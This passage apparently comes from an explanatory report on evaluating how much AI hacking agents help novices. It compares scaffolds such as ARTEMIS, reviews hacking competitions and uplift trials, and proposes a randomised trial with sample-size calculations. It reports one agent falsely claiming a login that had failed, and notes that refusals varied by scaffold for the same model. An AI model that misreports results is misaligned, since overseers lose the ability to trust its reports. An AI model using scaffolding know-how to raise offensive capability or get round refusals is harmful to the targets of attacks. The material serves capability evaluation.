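| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that mixed models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. This doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, because no other scaffold used the same mix. The three GPT-5 scores are more useful because they hold the model constant. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, lower than every professional, and 53.2 in ARTEMIS, higher than half of them.

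Part of that gain probably came from working for longer. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours. When ARTEMIS stops early, its software summarises the work so far, clears the model's memory and starts a new session. A novice could do some of this by telling an ordinary agent to carry on, so a better scaffold partly replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do.

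Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to the models. But the scaffolds also differed, because the mixed version changed supervisors between sessions to add variety. It also cost more than three times as much to run ($944 against $291 for 16 hours). In CyAgent, switching from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score by only four points, but a weak scaffold may have held both models back, as the Cybench agent seems to have done in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied. There were too few runs for statistical tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

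ARTEMIS's advantage also depended on the task. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent solved 45.9%, which correspond to 18 and 17 of 37 exercises. Lin and colleagues did not expect a large gain there, because ARTEMIS improves planning across many machines and each exercise has only one.

### Can software do the checking?

ARTEMIS has a separate module that checks each report before submitting it, a job that a novice could not do. The module first determines whether the report describes a plausible weakness, concerns a machine the agent may test, and is new. It then tries to reproduce the finding. If the report fails either step, the module sends it back to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise it rates the severity and writes up the result.

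Lin and colleagues write that this module greatly reduces false reports, but they did not run ARTEMIS without it. With GPT-5, 6 of ARTEMIS's 11 reports were valid, a slightly lower share than the 4 of 7 from Codex, which has no such module. ARTEMIS may have been attempting harder findings, but one of its five invalid reports was a duplicate, which the module should have caught. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid.

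In one faulty check, the agent took a normal server response as evidence that it had logged in to a system, and reported that it had. The server had actually sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed at once, even without security training.

### What an operator's knowledge adds

A small follow-up experiment comes closer to measuring the operator's effect. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had the GPT-5 version look for each one again. They varied only how much they told it, from detailed hints to just which machine to examine, and gave it up to two hours each time.

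The agent found three of the four with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints and two with slight ones. It succeeded once in the eight attempts with the least information. Each combination had only one attempt, but the pattern supports the researchers' conclusion that the agent had trouble recognising what was worth pursuing, rather than carrying out the attack. An expert operator could have supplied the missing information, but a novice usually could not.

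Some useful help requires no expertise. Four in five of the professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical screen. ARTEMIS works by typing commands and handled that screen badly, but a novice could look at it and describe it. On the other hand, the professionals gave up on one old server when their browsers would not open its page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

### What 500 hours of preparation bought

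Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. To test how much it matters, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outsiders to enter agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and ran the competitions with Hack The Box.

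In the first event, CAI and an individual competing as Imperturbable both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The team behind CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its system, while Imperturbable had spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Palisade's version of Claude Code, the off-the-shelf tool with a prompt for this kind of exercise, also solved 19. CAI ranked above Imperturbable, 20th to 33rd, only because it was faster.

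The agents had almost run out of challenges to solve, so we can't conclude that the other 483 hours were wasted. A week later, in a harder event with 62 challenges, CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5. Imperturbable did not enter. Palisade had not designed its software to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. That can't be the only reason for its lower score, since about 20 challenges did not require such interaction.

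Petrov and Volkov don't list the model behind each agent, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the scaffolds. The operators may have contributed too. Petrov and Volkov describe the entrants as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI competed in a "mostly autonomous" setup with minimal human supervision.

Older results for a single model give a cleaner comparison. Petrov and Volkov report that GPT-4o solved up to 40% of one set of hacking exercises when the set's creators tested it. Another team got the same model to 92% after five weeks of work. Palisade also underestimated AI before the first competition, when it chose challenges expecting AI to solve about half of them. Its own test agent then solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven entrants solved 19.

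Novices can benefit from elicitation without doing any of it, because once somebody publishes a scaffold, they can download it and use the product of the 500 hours of work. Some of the skill is harder to pass on. Imperturbable spent much of those 17 hours adjusting prompts, for example to stop the model guessing the flag and to make it inspect a task before choosing an approach. A novice is unlikely to know that an agent needs these instructions.

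In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. They add that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription has access to such a model. But a novice needs more than access, and the competition did not test whether novices could get the same result.

### Has any trial given novices an agent?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to a chatbot or an agent built on the same model. The nearest candidate is Anthropic's own trial of how much Claude Mythos Preview helps people write virology protocols, reported in the system card released with the model. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". People helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average,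 against 6.6 for those helped by Opus 4.6.

The label "agentic" might mean that people worked with an agent or that the agent worked alone. If the agent worked alone, 0.68 is a model-alone score and the trial has no delegation group. The participants may not have been novices either, since the trial could be the Anthropic test of people with doctoral-level expertise that Hindustan Times described. The result concerns written plans, not laboratory work.

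Developers have published few trials of any kind. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model.

The NeuroGrid contest was far larger, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that it may have produced the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But its teams chose whether to use AI.

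### A trial that would separate the effects

A trial could randomly assign novices to one of three groups. The first would have the internet only, the second a chatbot and the third an agent. The chatbot and the agent would use the same version of the same model, with the same safeguards, and everyone would have the same tasks and time limit. The evaluators would also run the agent many times without a novice, using a fixed prompt that contained only the participants' task description.

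In the invented results below, the success rate is 5% for the internet group, 15% for the chatbot group, 35% for the agent group and 60% for runs with the agent alone.

| Comparison | What it measures | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot group minus internet group | Uplift from the chatbot | 10 points |
| Agent group minus internet group | Uplift from the agent | 30 points |
| Agent group minus chatbot group | What novices gain from having an agent instead of a chatbot | 20 points |
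| Agent alone minus agent group | What novices still lose | 25 points |

The realised share would be 10/55, or 18%, with the chatbot and 30/55, or 55%, with the agent. Both shares use the agent's score as the model-alone score to make them comparable. In this example, delegation helps a great deal but doesn't remove the underperformance.

Evaluators can measure the effects of the model and the scaffold without more participants by running the agent alone. Replacing only the model with an older one would show the model's effect, and replacing only the scaffold with a simpler one would show the scaffold's. Evaluators should also test the older model in the simpler scaffold, because a better model may add little in a poor scaffold.

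The 25 points that novices lose could come from bad instructions or from bad supervision. To tell these apart, the evaluators could give each novice's first message to a fresh copy of the agent and let it finish alone. If 45% of these runs succeeded, bad instructions would account for 15 of the 25 points, and whatever novices did afterwards would account for the other 10.

Some people will treat the agent as a chatbot and ask it for one piece at a time. The main analysis should keep them in the agent group, because the question is what happens when novices have an agent, not what happens when they use it well. The logs could then show how many delegated:

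- **Interventions.** The software should save the agent's state just before each one. Letting a copy continue from there without the intervention, several times, shows whether it helped.
- **Right outputs rejected.** This gives r, the rate at which novices throw away correct work.
- **Wrong outputs accepted.** This gives the errors that novices miss, or 1 − φ.
- **Refusals.** A refusal can depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code refused the task outright, while ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same model.
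- **Cost and time.** A novice who stops an agent after $5 may have lost only because the evaluators let their own runs spend $20.

To measure the rejections and acceptances, the evaluators would have to grade intermediate outputs as well as final ones. They should also include tasks without a flag, so that novices have to judge success for themselves.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version and planning in advance for subgroups, including people with different amounts of AI experience. Fixing the version matters here because four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. The subgroups matter because experience with AI seemed to help beginners at William & Mary.

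### How many novices would it take?

The number depends on the difference the evaluators want to detect. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, and p̄ halfway between them, a standard formula for the number of people per group is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

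To tell 15% from 35%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.200 and 0.502. The square of their sum is 2.90, and dividing that by 0.2² gives 72.4, so each group needs 73 people. Telling 5% from 15% takes 141 people per group. In the invented example, the chatbot's 10-point uplift is the harder effect to detect, so the trial would need three groups of 141, or 423 people in total.

The next table applies the same formula to earlier trials. It shows how high the success rate would have to rise from 5% for each trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

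| Trial | People per group | Rise from 5% it could detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 | to about 60% |
| Active Site, laboratory | 76–77 | to about 20% |
| RAND, hacking | about 78 | to about 20% |
| Proposed trial | 141 | to 15% |
| Oxford, medical advice | about 325, if equal | to about 11% |

These comparisons are rough. Anthropic's trial, for example, graded plans on a detailed rubric, which can reveal smaller differences than a count of successes. RAND divided its participants into skill tiers, so its comparison among novices alone was weaker than the table suggests. The study by Zhang and colleagues does not fit the table because, on its written questions, the same people worked both with and without AI.

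The same guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's impact. This raises 73 to 124 and 141 to 239, so the three groups would need 717 people. Evaluators who can't recruit that many could name one main comparison in advance, probably agent against chatbot, and report the others as estimates with intervals.

It is also hard to show that novices who delegate do no worse than the agent alone. Suppose the agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, and 58% of the 141 novices with the agent succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' success rate runs from about 50% to 66%, so their true rate could still be ten points below the agent's.

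Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 423 people would cost about $5.3 million, but this is probably too high, because most of the costs were fixed and a hacking trial needs no laboratory. He thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. A four-person team spent more than a year on Active Site's trial.

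### How to read a score from an agent working alone

Most evaluators will have to decide without this trial. They will have a score from an agent working alone and will need to judge how close a novice could come to it.

An agent's score is a fair estimate of how a novice would do by delegating the task to it if the novice would start with the same complete task description, the work happens entirely on a computer, and success is obvious. The novice must also be able to get the same model and scaffold with the same safeguards. RAND's challenges meet most of these conditions. AISI's tests with safeguards switched off don't meet the safeguards condition, at least for novices using a commercial model.

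An agent's score overstates what it would achieve for a novice with a vague goal. The evaluators' prompt specifies which system to work on and what counts as finished, but a novice may not know either. ARTEMIS mostly failed to find the four weaknesses when it had little information, and a novice's instructions would often be closer to that than to detailed hints.

Scores also overstate what a novice gets from an agent when the novice can't tell which results are wrong. If evaluators mark 11 reports and find six valid, they can credit the agent with six successes, but the novice doesn't know which five are wrong. Evaluators could correct for this by having the agent choose one result and scoring only that one. Similarly, when an agent gets five tries, a success in any of them should count only if the novice could recognise it.

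For physical work, the agent's score covers only the planning. If an agent produced a workable plan 95% of the time, and novices successfully carried out 41% of workable plans, as in the DNA assembly task, about 39% of attempts would succeed.

The score can also be too low, most often because the scaffold is weak. GPT-4o's rise from 40% to 92% shows how large the error can be. Evaluators should test the best scaffold that novices can download, not only a simple one of their own, and repeat the test when a better one appears, because novices may use a tool released months after the evaluation.

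Agents working alone also get stuck where a little human help would be enough. Novices could learn to deal with a hung process, describe a screen, or tell an agent that stopped early to continue. Evaluators could allow such help through a few scripted messages, such as "keep going", that require no knowledge of the task. They should report any expert steering separately.

These errors run in opposite directions, so evaluators can't correct every score with the same discount. If a trial found that novices realised 55% of an agent's possible uplift, 55% would be a reasonable first guess for the next model on similar tasks, but the share could change as agents need less supervision. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do.
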